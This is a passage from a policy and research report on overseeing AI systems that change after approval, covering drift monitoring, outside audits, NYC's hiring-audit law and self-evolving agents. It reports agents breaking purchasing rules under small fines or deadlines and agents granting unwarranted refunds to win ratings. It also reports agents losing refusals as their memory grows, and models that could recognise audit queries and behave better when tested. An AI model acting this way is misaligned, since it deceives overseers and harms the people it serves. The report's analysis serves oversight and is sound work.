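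No batch from the first hospital caused a false alarm. Even if the 100 batches of each size had been fully independent, that result would be consistent with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3%. Every batch from the second hospital tested a complete switch of hospital, and a gradual change in the mix of patients would be harder to detect. The switch never moved the score past 0.90, so the alarm about the released model would have depended on a measured loss of accuracy.

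### Late answers and declines that nobody reports

The drift score detects covariate shift but not concept drift, so it would miss the effect of a new medical definition of sepsis. It also examines each feature separately, so it can miss a change in how two features relate to each other.

To detect these problems, a hospital has to compare predictions with what happened to patients. Suppose again that detection falls from 80% to 70%. With a 5% risk of a false alarm, the hospital would need about 110 sepsis cases to have an 80% chance of noticing the drop. At 20 cases a month, that would take more than five months, however often the software updates its dashboard.

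Treatment can also hide whether an alarm was correct. If a doctor responds to the alarm and prevents sepsis, the record shows an alert for a patient who never developed it. A hospital can reduce this problem by having clinicians review a sample of charts, including those of patients who triggered no alarm. The AEGIS trial avoided the problem by using completed hospital stays. One of the most influential inputs to its model was the length of the patient's stay in intensive care, which nobody knows until the patient leaves.

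National reporting systems are a weak substitute for local measurement. Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, studied reports to the FDA's database of device problems from 2010 to 2023 and linked 943 of them to 823 AI devices. Two products, a system for identifying microbes and a blood glucose monitor, accounted for 594 of the reports (63%). Their makers may report more diligently, and the database doesn't record how often people use each device, so these counts don't show that the two products are the worst.

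Of the 943 reported events, 857 were classed as malfunctions, 84 as injuries and two as deaths. In both deaths, the report itself indicated no link to the device. All the reports lacked the event's location, and 73% omitted whether the reporter was a health professional, compared with 43% for medical devices in general.

The main problem is that the system collects individual failures, which better forms would not fix. If a device gives a patient an 80% chance of having a disease and the patient turns out to be healthy, that patient may be one of the expected 20%. If it gives 100 patients the same 80% and only 30 are ill, the device is clearly wrong, but no single case shows it. Gradual decline and drift are therefore not reportable events under the FDA's rules. Babic and colleagues propose that manufacturers report every quarter on changes to training data and conditions of use, and on how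 the device performs for different groups.

The gap can also make figures look more reassuring than they are. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found reported adverse events for 5.2% of AI devices cleared up to July 2023, and recalls for 5.8%. Both rates are lower than for comparable devices without AI, but the adverse event rate would not reflect a slow loss of accuracy.

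Hospitals can define a problem more broadly than the regulator does. Guidance issued in 2025 by the Coalition for Health AI and the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, counts a decline in an AI system's performance as a patient safety event (Duke-Margolis, 2026). A hospital that adopts this definition can investigate a falling detection rate before anyone can link it to a particular injury.

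### Utah's prescribing pilot

Reviewers can also begin with people checking everything and do less as evidence accumulates. On 5 October 2026, Utah began a pilot that lets an AI from the company Nolla Health issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. Becker's Hospital Review (October 2026) described it in "Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions". The AI can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin, which limits the harm a mistake could do. Human review loosens in stages:

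- A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients before it takes effect.
- Up to the 500th patient, a physician reviews each decision afterwards.
- From then on, a physician checks a weekly sample.

If physicians found no serious errors in the first 100 cases, they could be 95% confident that the true rate was below about 3%. After 500 cases without a serious error, that limit would fall to about 0.6%. These figures would apply only to the version that treated those patients. As of early December 2026, no public rule had been found that restarts the count after a model update. Without such a rule, physicians could review only a weekly sample of a new version's cases from the start, because of the previous version's record.

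Restarting the whole review after every small change would be wasteful. Nolla could instead run the new version on the 500 stored cases and have a physician examine every prescription that differs. If few prescriptions differed and the physician accepted the differences, the review could continue at its current stage. A larger change, such as a new underlying model or a longer list of drugs, should return the pilot to the stage where each prescription needs prior approval.

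The physicians also judge the decision rather than its result. Acne treatments usually take weeks to work, so a prescription can look sensible at review and still fail to help the patient. The weekly sample would be more informative if it included patients treated two or three months earlier.

### When the monitor is wrong

Critics of continuous review object that the monitor is one more system that can fail. *Governing at Machine Speed* (2026) proposes an AI layer to enforce company policy on other AI systems. It concedes that this layer can block legitimate work or miss real threats, that it slows every interaction, and that attackers may target it. As a safeguard, it proposes that people set the layer's rules and thresholds and keep recalibrating it.

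Frequent checks will eventually raise false alarms. A monthly check with a 5% false-alarm rate has a 46% chance of raising at least one false alarm in a year. If every alarm switched off the sepsis software, patients would lose its protection for no reason whenever an alarm was false, so most alarms should start an investigation instead. An automatic stop makes more sense where a wrong action is hard to undo and a pause does little damage, as with an agent about to transfer money.

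Marín and Chaudhary would let automatic controls only tighten, so that an attacker can't cause them to loosen. They also describe how tightening can become unfair. If the system has little data about a group, the group's behaviour looks unusual, so the system blocks more of its requests and then counts those blocks as further signs of unusual behaviour. Someone outside the automatic process therefore needs the authority to loosen a control after examining the evidence.

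A monitor that works perfectly may still measure the wrong thing. In the AEGIS trial on brain tumours, the fixed test set contained only scans taken after treatment. When the team added pre-surgery scans to the training data, scores on the test set fell from 0.742 to 0.698, and the software rejected five models in a row. Over the same period, scores on the incoming pre-surgery scans rose as high as 0.931. The test set could not show whether those rejections protected patients, because that depends on which kind of patient the hospital treats.

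Averages can also hide poor performance in one group of patients. Afdideh and colleagues called the differences between groups in the sepsis trial small, although sensitivity differed by up to 12 percentage points between age or sex groups. No threshold defined a gap of that size as a problem. They also warn that someone could corrupt training data in a way that harms one group while the overall figures stay steady. They suggest keeping an earlier, validated version running in the background and investigating when the two versions' outputs begin to differ, especially for one group of patients.

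The monitor also needs testing. Staff can plant faults in the data it checks and review a random sample of the cases it passed. People who didn't build the system should judge the results. *AI Morbidity and Mortality* (2026) proposes that hospitals adapt for AI the meetings in which doctors review deaths and complications. It calls for a standing group that is independent of AI developers and vendors and reports to the hospital's patient safety or quality leadership. After each failure the monitor missed, such a group could investigate why and change what the monitor measures.

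## Repeated audits by outsiders

The people who change a system usually want the change released, and if they overlooked a danger while building a version, they may well overlook it again while checking that version. Internal auditors are further from the work, but they are employed by the same company. An outside auditor can report to customers, regulators or job applicants, who would otherwise have to take the developer's word.

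An independent auditor may lack the skill to assess the system, and even a sound audit may cover a version that the company has since replaced. Auditors therefore have to re-examine an adaptive system repeatedly.

### How auditors already handle change

Accountants have long given opinions on things that change over time. A SOC 2 report, designed by the American accountants' body AICPA, covers how a service company protects the systems and data its customers rely on. In a Type 1 report, the auditor gives an opinion on whether the company's controls were well designed on one date. A Type 2 report also covers whether the controls worked over a period, often six or twelve months. Trend Hunter's *DuploCloud Completes Its SOC 2 Type II Examination* describes one that assessed both design and operation "over a defined period".

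Suppose a vendor requires every model to pass a fairness test before it reaches customers. For a Type 1 report dated 30 June, the auditor checks that the rule makes sense and that the vendor has the staff and software to apply it. For a Type 2 report covering January to June, the auditor also picks releases from those six months and looks for each one's test results.

The Type 2 method suits adaptive systems because it treats a stream of releases as normal. But the audit period ends before the report appears. For the months since, customers often get a "bridge letter", in which the company's own managers state that nothing important has changed. So there may be no outside evidence about the version in use today.

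Auditors also offer two levels of assurance. For reasonable assurance, they gather enough evidence to state a positive opinion, such as that the controls worked. For limited assurance, they do less work, mostly asking questions and looking for anomalies, and conclude only that they found nothing to suggest the controls failed. A buyer could ask for limited assurance after a small update and reasonable assurance after a large one.

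Sampling needs more adjustment because it works well when the items are alike, and an adaptive system's decisions come from different versions. If a hiring tool gets a new version every month and an auditor draws 25 of the year's decisions at random, each version has an 11% chance of being left out. On average, the sample would miss more than one of the twelve versions. The auditor should draw some decisions from each version.

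ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, sets requirements for the bodies that certify AI management systems under ISO/IEC 42001. It adds AI-specific requirements, including on auditors' competence, to the general rules for certification bodies. The general rules require a certified company to tell its certifier promptly about major changes to the management system, and they let the certifier visit at short notice. This is a useful pattern for a review trigger. But retraining a model doesn't change the management system, so the certifier may not hear about it until the next yearly visit.

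| Audit practice | What it assumes | Use for a system that changes |
|---|---|---|
| Opinion at one date | The thing examined stays the same | Valid for a named version only |
| Opinion over a period | The same controls applied throughout | Good for release procedures, weak for the newest model |
| Random sampling | The items are alike | Works if the auditor samples each version separately |
| Yearly surveillance visit | Little changes between visits | Good for procedures; models also need visits after particular events |
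| Reasonable or limited assurance | The criteria are settled beforehand | Depth of work can follow the size of the change |

One newer scheme tests the AI product itself, and more often. Bramwell (2026), in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, reports that the AICPA and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) are jointly offering a review of the business risks of AI systems and agents. The review combines a SOC 2 examination with certification under AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, that certification includes quarterly red-teaming, in which testers try to make the agent misbehave. An agent updated weekly would still go through about 13 versions between tests.

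### New York City's annual bias audit

New York City's Local Law 144 is one of the first laws anywhere to require an independent bias audit of an algorithm, according to Data & Society's *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection*. It covers automated tools that employers use to decide whom to hire or promote. N'dure, in *NYC Local Law 144*, lists an employer's three main duties:

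- commission an independent bias audit of the tool every year
- publish a summary of the results on its website
- tell candidates at least 10 business days before it uses the tool on them

The city council passed the law in 2021, and the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection began enforcing it on 5 July 2023. Fines start at $500 and rise to $1,500 for repeat violations.

The auditor calculates how often the tool selects people of each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two. A group's impact ratio is its selection rate divided by that of the most-selected group. If a tool shortlists 20% of men and 15% of women, the women's ratio is 0.75. Under a rule of thumb in US employment law, a ratio below 0.8 suggests possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a low one and keep using the tool.

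Neither the law nor the city's rules require a new audit when the tool changes. The published summary must give the date of the audit and the date the employer began using the tool, but it need not give a version number. If a vendor replaces the model a month after the audit, the employer can argue that it is still the same tool and rely on the old result for 11 more months.

The next audit might not reveal the problem either, because auditors normally analyze a tool's past decisions. Suppose the tool shortlists 20% of men all year, and 18% of women until an update at the start of November lowers the women's rate to 12%. If the same number of women apply each month, their rate for the year is 17%, and the impact ratio is 0.85. The updated version's ratio is only 0.60. An audit that covers a period therefore needs a separate result for each version of the tool.

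For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright, Roxana Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators check the websites of 391 employers for the audit reports and notices required by New York City's Local Law 144. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. The missing reports don't prove that employers broke the law, because it covers only tools that largely replace or heavily influence human judgement, and each employer decides whether its tool does. Nearly all the published audits had impact ratios above 0.8. That is weak evidence that hiring tools are fair, since an employer with a bad result has a reason to decide that its tool falls outside the law.

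In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the city's enforcement. *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the Comptroller's team found 17 potential cases of non-compliance among 32 companies where the department had found only one. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) adds that the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective", partly because of how the department handled complaints. The department struggled most with employers that neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted an audit, which is when applicants most need a regulator's help.

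Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the Comptroller made 13 recommendations and that the department has agreed to adopt most of them. The gap between one finding and 17 is a good argument for a second, independent review, even though nobody has confirmed all 17. It also suggests that the scheme mostly failed before auditors' skill could matter. A city that wants to repeat the experiment should first require employers to register their tools, including any they believe are exempt, and to give reasons for each exemption.

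### Guarantees about a model that its owner can change

An audit certificate would be more useful if it also covered some future versions of a system, and researchers have worked out mathematically when it can. The usual measure in this work is statistical parity, the difference between two groups' selection rates. If a tool shortlists 20% of men and 15% of women, the difference is 5 percentage points.

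In *Active Fairness Auditing*, Yan and Zhang (2022) consider a company that changes its model after an audit. An auditor may accurately measure a model's fairness gap using a set of test cases, or queries, but the company could then switch to a model that gives the same answers to those queries and treats other people differently. To keep the estimate accurate after such a switch, the auditor has to choose queries whose answers rule out every model with a gap that differs from the estimate by more than a chosen margin.

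This guarantee holds only if the auditor knows the family of models from which the company will choose, such as all scoring rules that add up ten weighted inputs, and if the new model gives the same answers as the old one to all the audited queries. There can be so many of these queries that their answers nearly determine the whole model, which leaves the company little room to improve it.

Flexible models are even harder to audit. Godinot and colleagues proved in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (2024) that if a company's models can fit any data, no method of choosing queries works better than picking them at random. Large neural networks come close to meeting this condition. A random sample gives a good estimate for the current model, but it doesn't limit how the next one can treat people outside the sample.

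Ajarra and Basu (2026), in *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates*, drop the requirement that old answers stay the same. Their method has three steps:

1. The company gives the auditor a random sample of cases with the current model's decisions. The auditor does not need to know what kind of model made them.
2. The company names the class of models it may move to, such as decision trees of a certain size.
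3. The auditor estimates the current gap and searches the new class for models with the same gap.

In a "weak" audit, the auditor needs to find only one such model, while in a "strong" audit the auditor tries to find all of them so that the company can choose freely among them.

For a weak audit of a class with *N* models, about (18/ε²) × ln(8*N*/δ) cases are enough, where ε is the permitted error in the gap and δ is the chance of exceeding it. With 1,000 possible models, an error of 5 percentage points and a 5% chance of failure, the formula gives about 86,000 cases. Measuring the gap of one fixed model that precisely would take about 1,500. Increasing the number of possible models to a million would raise the formula's result by only about 60%, but halving the permitted error would quadruple it. The formula covers the worst case, so fewer cases might be enough.

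Most real classes contain infinitely many models. The difficulty of an audit then depends on how many different patterns of treatment of the two groups the class can produce, which Ajarra and Basu measure with a quantity they call the SP dimension. If the SP dimension is finite, a weak audit is possible, and the number of cases it needs grows roughly in proportion to that dimension. If the class can sort arbitrarily large sets of cases in every possible way, neither kind of audit can work. This result does not apply to real networks, because they have a finite number of parameters, but a large network may require an impractically large sample.

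In small experiments, Ajarra and Basu started with a simple statistical model and considered replacing it with a neural network or a random forest, which combines many decision trees. With 1,000 cases, the error in the estimated gap was 2.3 percentage points on criminal-justice data and 0.8 on student data. The text also reports errors below 0.5 points for the candidate replacements, but these are presumably errors in a different measure.

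Even a perfect audit of this kind would guarantee only that the gap stays the same. The tool could remain as unfair as it was, or stay fair but become useless at finding good candidates. The guarantee also fails if the mix of applicants changes.

A simpler approach is to count disagreements between the old and new versions, as in the earlier accuracy example, but separately for each group. If the versions disagree about 2% of the women and 1% of the men in a private set of cases, the gap on those cases can't have changed by more than 3 percentage points. The auditor needs no theory about the model, and a few thousand cases are enough to be useful. But the company has to hand over every version, and it must not learn which cases are in the set.

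### One model under different instructions

Changes to an agent's instructions matter as well as changes to its model. In one experiment from *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) asked twelve language models, each acting as a company's purchasing assistant, to choose a supplier of printer toner. The instructions mentioned an environmental regulation, and the researchers counted a choice as compliant if the supplier had an ISO 14001 certificate. The two certified suppliers charged $5,200 and $5,800, while three uncertified ones charged about $3,000 and delivered faster.

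The researchers varied how the instructions presented the regulation and what they revealed about fines, and ran each combination 25 times. The table gives the percentage of compliant answers for five of the models.

| Model | Command, no fine mentioned | Command, small and unlikely fine | Neutral mention, no fine mentioned | Certificate optional, large and likely fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 4.7 Flash | 83 | 62 | 19 | 27 |
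| Gemini 3 Flash | 100 | 34 | 40 | 18 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 100 | 100 | 60 | 68 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 100 | 100 | 81 | 100 |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Across all the combinations, compliance ranged from 43.5% for the worst model to 89.5% for the best. Those averages exaggerate the rule-breaking, because in a third of the combinations the instructions allowed the agent to use any supplier, so a cheap choice broke no rule. The neutral wording quoted in the paper mentions a regulation on large purchases but doesn't explain what it requires.

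The commands give the clearest comparison. With no fine mentioned, ten of the twelve models complied every time. When the instructions added that an audit was unlikely and the fine was $2,400, compliance fell to 34% for Gemini 3 Flash and 48% for Gemma 4, while five of the ten stayed at 100%. The small fine seems to have acted as a price for breaking the rule, an effect that economists have also found in people. An auditor who tested only the plain command would have rated all ten models equally. Even a perfect score in 25 trials is consistent with a violation rate of up to about 11%.

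Time pressure had the largest effect. With the neutral wording and a small fine, every model complied 9% of the time or less when an employee mentioned an urgent deadline. When the researchers added an instruction to follow all laws whatever the user asked, only Qwen returned to 100% compliance. Ten of the models were open-weight ones that companies can run themselves, and the scenario was a single simulated purchase, so the percentages may not carry over to stronger models or other rules.

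Okamoto and colleagues conclude that a one-time test is not enough where compliance matters, and that companies should monitor every transaction. Repeating the same test each year would not be enough for an outside auditor either. The auditor should vary the wording, incentives and pressure, and test again when someone rewrites the agent's instructions. Reading the agent's explanations would help, since the agent mentioned the rule in 96% of 6,743 violations. But two of the most compliant models had the highest share of violations with no such mention, so the auditor should also check the purchases.

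### Auditors for the largest AI companies

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to outside audits in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which they signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers: controls on the most capable models during training and use, an internal team that checks those controls, an outside auditor or evaluator who assesses whether the controls work, and an independent board committee that receives the reports. The accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements.

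The companies set the first deadlines on 3 December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

- By 31 December 2026, each company will form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls.
- By 31 January 2027, it will have minimum internal standards for those controls, and will aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance.

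The auditors have no deadline for finishing any work. They will also be in place up to a month before the standards, although an audit needs criteria. If a company asks its new auditor to help write the standards, the auditor will later judge its own work. The auditor's job is also unclear. According to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies will form a team and hire an auditor "to monitor model safety", which is a different task from assessing whether the company's controls work.

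Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord doesn't specify who is qualified to be an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. Desai runs a firm that sells AI audits and would benefit from stricter rules on who can do them, but the accord does leave these points undefined. For models that change often, the companies should also decide whether a new release requires another audit.

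The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice generally requires signatories to bring in qualified independent evaluators for models that pose systemic risks, unless a model is similarly safe to one they have already assessed. This exemption saves repeat work on minor versions, but it also lets the company judge first whether a version is similarly safe.

### Cost, access, incentives and speed

Few organisations could pay for a full outside audit of every release. Desai warns that an expensive process would shut out smaller developers, and argues that expectations should match the risk. Employers can also share costs. New York's rules let several employers rely on one audit of the same tool, but an employer that has already used the tool must contribute its own data. Pooled results can hide a problem at one employer, so the auditor should identify any employer whose figures stand out.

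Auditors can measure a model's selection rates and errors by sending it cases and recording the answers. They do not need to see its weights, which may address developers' objection that access exposes trade secrets. It is harder to confirm that the model under test is the one customers use. A company could give auditors a more careful version, or recognise their queries and treat them differently. Auditors can guard against this by testing through an ordinary customer account without warning, and by comparing the results with a sample of logged decisions.

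The developer usually chooses and pays the auditor, who may hope to be hired again. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a test of a remedy in Gujarat, India. Factories there chose and paid their own pollution auditors, who routinely reported emissions just under the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central pool and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories they audited polluted less. An AI system's behaviour is harder to recheck than pollution, but a regulator or an industry fund could assign and pay AI auditors in the same way. The AIUC-1 scheme has a related weakness, because AIUC accredits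 the auditors who apply its standard.

The most serious objection to repeated outside audits is that they are slow. Ajarra and Basu note that a comprehensive audit can take several months. If an auditor spends three months on a system with weekly releases, the company will be about 13 versions past the first one tested by the time the report is ready. The report should therefore name the versions tested, and the company should attach a list of every change since.

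The interval between audits matters too. If a fault is equally likely to appear at any time, it will be present for an average of six months before the next yearly audit, or six weeks before the next quarterly one. A hiring tool that screens 1,000 applicants a month would screen about 6,000 people in the first case and 1,500 in the second. Automated monitoring can catch some faults sooner, and the auditor can check between visits that the monitoring still works. A new purpose, a new underlying model or a jump in complaints should trigger an early audit. The contract should name these events and give the auditor direct access to the change log, so that the developer doesn't decide alone whether one has occurred.

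## Can the changes be foreseen? Agents, general-purpose models and linked systems

An advance plan needs a list of changes with a test for each, and a fresh review needs an earlier version to compare with the new one. Both therefore need a baseline and a boundary that defines what counts as part of the system. A sepsis alarm for adults in intensive care has a baseline and a clear boundary. But a general-purpose assistant may have no assessed purpose, an agent's memory can change every day, and a hospital's linked systems may come from several suppliers, none of whom can see the whole system. If reviewers can't foresee changes in these cases, they will have to rely more on continuous measurement and repeated audits.

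### Systems with no assessed purpose

In an example from CERRE, a supplier sells a chat assistant built on a general-purpose model. The assistant isn't high-risk under the AI Act, so nobody has carried out a conformity assessment that defines its purpose. A customer then writes software that sends the assistant a job description and CVs and gets back a ranked shortlist. The model hasn't changed, but the customer is now using it for hiring, which is a high-risk use. Under Article 25(1)(c), the customer becomes the provider and has to carry out the conformity assessment, which supplies the missing baseline.

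Everyday use is harder to classify. Suppose the company instead gives the assistant to all its staff. Recruiters still rank applicants themselves, but they use the assistant to summarise CVs, and some ask it to compare candidates' skills and degrees. CERRE finds it unclear whether this use is close enough to a listed purpose to make the company a provider. If it is, many ordinary customers would become providers of high-risk systems.

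The Act also lets a provider classify a system in a listed area as not high-risk if it only prepares for a decision and poses no significant risk. Summarising one CV might qualify, but systematically comparing twenty is harder to describe as mere preparation. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the Commission's draft guidelines on classification make the intended purpose decisive, and having a human take the final decision does not change the classification. That test works for a product sold to recruiters, but an assistant sold for general use has no single purpose to examine.

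An agent may take on a high-risk use that no person chose. Suppose a manager tells an agent to fill a vacancy, and the agent reads the applications, scores them and invites five people to interview, although nobody assigned it to rank applicants. CERRE considers Article 25(1)(c) poorly suited to a purpose that emerges from the system's own behaviour. The draft guidelines would assess an agent's linked actions together if they serve a high-risk purpose. This helps to identify the system, but not the person responsible for its purpose. CERRE's examples are hypothetical, and it does not report how often agents take on such tasks.

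An employer can create its own baseline by listing the tasks an agent may do, testing them, and treating any other task as a change. Rules on an agent's sequence of actions can enforce part of the list. But someone has to think beforehand of which combinations of actions to forbid, and an agent with access to email, calendars and staff files can combine actions in a great many ways.

### How memory and home-made tools change an agent

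In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) studied agents that improve themselves through experience. They use "misevolution" to mean unintended harmful results of this process. They tested changes to an agent's model, memory, tools and workflow (the sequence of steps it follows). For three of these tests, the table shows the results before the change, after it, and after a simple fix that added a warning to the agent's instructions.

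| What changed | What the researchers measured | Before | After | With a warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory: a coding agent stored strategies from three rounds of fixing bugs | Harmful coding requests refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Memory: agents received records of past cases and the feedback on them | Unsafe choices in 40 cases from sales, service, medicine and finance | 0% | 71.8% | 51.4% |
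| Workflow: software redesigned it over 20 rounds to improve coding | Harmful coding requests refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |

The drop in refusals overstates the harm, because the coding agent neither refused nor succeeded in 25% of cases after its memory grew. It successfully complied with 20.6% of the harmful requests, up from 0.6%. The stored strategies were about fixing bugs, so a reviewer reading them would have had little reason to expect any effect on refusals.

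One stored event can be enough to change an agent's behavior. In a simulation of customer service, an agent behaved safely for about 50 interactions, then granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. It began to treat refunds as a way to earn high ratings, and its safety collapsed by round 60. The researchers used only ten test queries at each point, so the timing is clearer than the size of the effect.

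Shao and colleagues studied tools by giving agents 25 pairs of tasks. In one pair, the agent first unpacked an ordinary archive and could save the tool it wrote for the job. It then had to unpack a second archive, which might contain a file path designed to reach outside the chosen folder. Across eight models, agents handled the second task unsafely in 65.5% of cases on average, and in 76% with the worst model. Flawed tools accounted for 34.5 percentage points of the average. The other 31 points came from cases where the tool was sound but the agent used it without a check that the new task needed. Perfect inspection of every new tool would therefore have prevented only about half of the failures.

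These are small, artificial tests of 2025 models. The researchers wrote the 40 sets of past cases by hand. The main tool results include no comparison with agents that wrote fresh code for the second task, and such agents might have made many of the same mistakes. The memory results are stronger evidence of change because they compare the same model with and without the stored material.

Later experiments avoided some of these weaknesses. In *Remembering More, Risking More*, Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) studied whether routine memories make an agent less safe when nobody is attacking it. They built up an office assistant's memory from streams of about 4,000 interactions, froze a copy after every 200, and put the same 40 requests to each frozen copy. They also ran each request without memory. They counted a failure only if the answer was unsafe with memory, safe without it, and traceable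 to something stored.

The failure rate rose to about 30–50% in memory designs that searched widely through old material, but stayed at about 10–20% in a design that favoured recent exchanges. The researchers chose requests that had already caused at least one failure in a pilot, so these rates don't show how often an ordinary user would see a problem. With randomly chosen requests, the failure rate was lower but also rose as memory grew.

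Keeping the requests fixed was important because changes in an agent's inputs can also increase violations. When the team ran an agent through a real mailbox from the energy company Enron, violations increased even without memory, because the emails became more sensitive as the company approached collapse. A reviewer who only plotted failures over time would have wrongly blamed the agent's memory.

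One of their examples shows how an agent can make a claim that appears in none of its records. It had stored two emails about severance pay, one mentioning £15,000 and the other £25,000, and summarised them as a range. When a third employee asked what to expect, the agent promised £20,000.

Al-Tawaha and colleagues also tested coding agents that keep their notes in plain text files. In all seven combinations of model and platform, the agents exposed passwords and keys more often when their memory held more routine text. GPT-5.4 exposed them in two of 20 tasks on one platform and six of 20 on another. The baseline should therefore record the platform as well.

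When an agent remembers a user's personal preferences, they can affect settings that have nothing to do with them. In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave agents memories such as a user's habit of skimming novels, then asked them to do professional work such as merging a large product catalogue. The agent might then choose a quick data check instead of a thorough one. Across 105 scenarios and eight models, between 38% and 83% of the important settings got worse, compared with 5–12% when the memories were neutral.

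The researchers had refined each scenario over up to four attempts to make the effect as large as possible, so these are worst cases. Some memories also shared words with the tool's settings. When the researchers swapped memories between scenarios to remove the overlap, 85% of the effect remained for Gemini 3.1 Pro but only 41% for GPT-5.4. They then scanned 6,062 real tools and flagged 10% as vulnerable. When they tested 50 flagged and 50 unflagged tools, they could induce the effect in 42 of the flagged tools and three of the unflagged ones. A reviewer can therefore at least predict which tools need closer testing.

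Warnings alone do not solve the problem. The fixes in the table are only partial, and *MemEvoBench* (2026) found that fixed instructions were not enough when agents received misleading memories and biased feedback. Reviewers can do better by freezing the memory every month, running the same tests with and without it, and restoring an earlier copy if the results get worse.

### An approved update that upsets two other systems

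In CERRE's hospital example, four AI systems from different vendors pass results to one another. Each has its own conformity assessment and works acceptably alone.

| System | What it does | What it receives |
|---|---|---|
| A | Estimates a patient's risk of death or serious complications before surgery | Test results and health records |
| B | Suggests how much anaesthetic to give during surgery | Vital signs and System A's risk rating |
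| C | Warns ward staff when a patient is deteriorating | Vital signs and System A's risk class, which sets how easily the alarm goes off |
| D | Helps to allocate beds and plan discharges | System C's estimate that a patient will deteriorate |

System A's vendor recalibrates its model on a larger and more recent group of patients, and the model becomes more accurate for elderly people. The vendor had declared this kind of update in a change control plan, so it probably isn't a substantial modification. But Systems B and C were validated on System A's old scores, and the new scores they receive have a different meaning, so System C may get worse even though nobody has changed it.

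CERRE gives no figures, but a made-up example shows how this could happen. Suppose the old System A overestimated the risk for older patients and put 300 of every 1,000 patients in its high-risk class, while the new version puts 200 there. System C now applies looser alarm limits to the 100 patients who changed class. If ten of them deteriorate, and System C catches 90% of such cases with tight limits but 70% with loose ones, it will miss three patients instead of one. The loose limits suited the patients the old version classed as low-risk, but the low-risk group now includes these 100 patients too.

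The hospital could find this before the update goes live. It would run both versions of System A on 1,000 stored cases, pass both sets of scores through test copies of the other systems, and examine every patient whose result differed. The 100 changes of class would show up immediately. This takes work, because four vendors with quarterly updates would require 16 such tests a year. The hospital would also need advance notice and the right to delay an update.

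System A's vendor could have foreseen part of the problem. It may not know which products use its score, but it can assume that some do. Its plan could limit how many patients change class in one update and require the vendor to warn hospitals when an update exceeds that limit. If the plan tests only System A's accuracy, the harmful update would pass.

### Who answers for the change

Article 25 mainly deals with people who deliberately change a system or its purpose. The table shows how it applies to the cases above under CERRE's interpretation.

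| What happens | Who answers under the AI Act | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
| A customer substantially modifies a high-risk system | The customer, as the new provider | How the original provider would find out |
| A customer builds a hiring tool on a general-purpose assistant | The customer, as the new provider | How much help the original supplier owes |
| Recruiters use a general assistant to compare applicants | Possibly their employer, as a new provider | How close the use must be to a listed purpose |
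| An agent starts to rank applicants without an instruction to do so | No clear answer | How the agent's supplier and the company using it divide responsibility |
| Stored experience changes how a high-risk system behaves | The provider, if its assessment anticipated such learning and set limits | Who made a change that goes beyond those limits |
| An approved update to one system upsets another | Each provider, for its own system | Who answers for the combination |

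When a customer becomes the new provider, Article 25(2) requires the original provider to supply necessary information, reasonable technical access and other help, particularly for the conformity assessment. This duty doesn't arise if the original provider clearly stated that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. The original provider could therefore avoid the duty with a sentence in its terms of use, although the Act doesn't specify where the restriction must appear or whether the provider must also enforce it with technical safeguards.

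Article 25(4) requires companies that supply parts of a high-risk system, including AI tools and services, to agree in writing with the system's provider on the information and access the provider needs to comply. It has no exemption for suppliers that ban high-risk use, so they may still owe the provider help if their product becomes a component of such a system.

CERRE finds that the Act says little about how companies should tell one another about modifications. Someone who modifies a system appears to have no direct duty to inform the original provider. A supplier with thousands of customers may not be able to see how they use its model. In the hospital example, the Act's clearest duties to share information might not help, because System A's vendor may have no contract with System C's. The hospital deals with both vendors, so its contracts have to require them to share information about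 modifications. It should also name the person who decides whether to accept each update.

The draft guidelines would classify several systems as one if their joint output materially influences a decision about an individual. The hospital's four products might therefore form a single high-risk system. Because the hospital connected them, it could plausibly be the provider, but few hospitals are equipped to carry out a conformity assessment for software they did not write.

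### The case that agents do not really learn

Lasser-Chere, Akidau and Millstone (2026), in *The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem*, argue that psychological words mislead people about agents. When a company says that an agent "learned" from a customer, the model's weights usually have not changed. The software has stored some text to retrieve later. An agent's "memory" is likewise a database or a set of files. They accept that training changes a model, and they take no position on whether agents have inner lives.

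If they are right, many changes that sound mysterious are ordinary changes to data and configuration. An engineer can give a memory file a version number, compare it with last week's copy and restore the old one. Lasser-Chere and colleagues say the measures that make a system reliable are version pinning (using a fixed version until someone chooses to change it), data monitoring and rollback.

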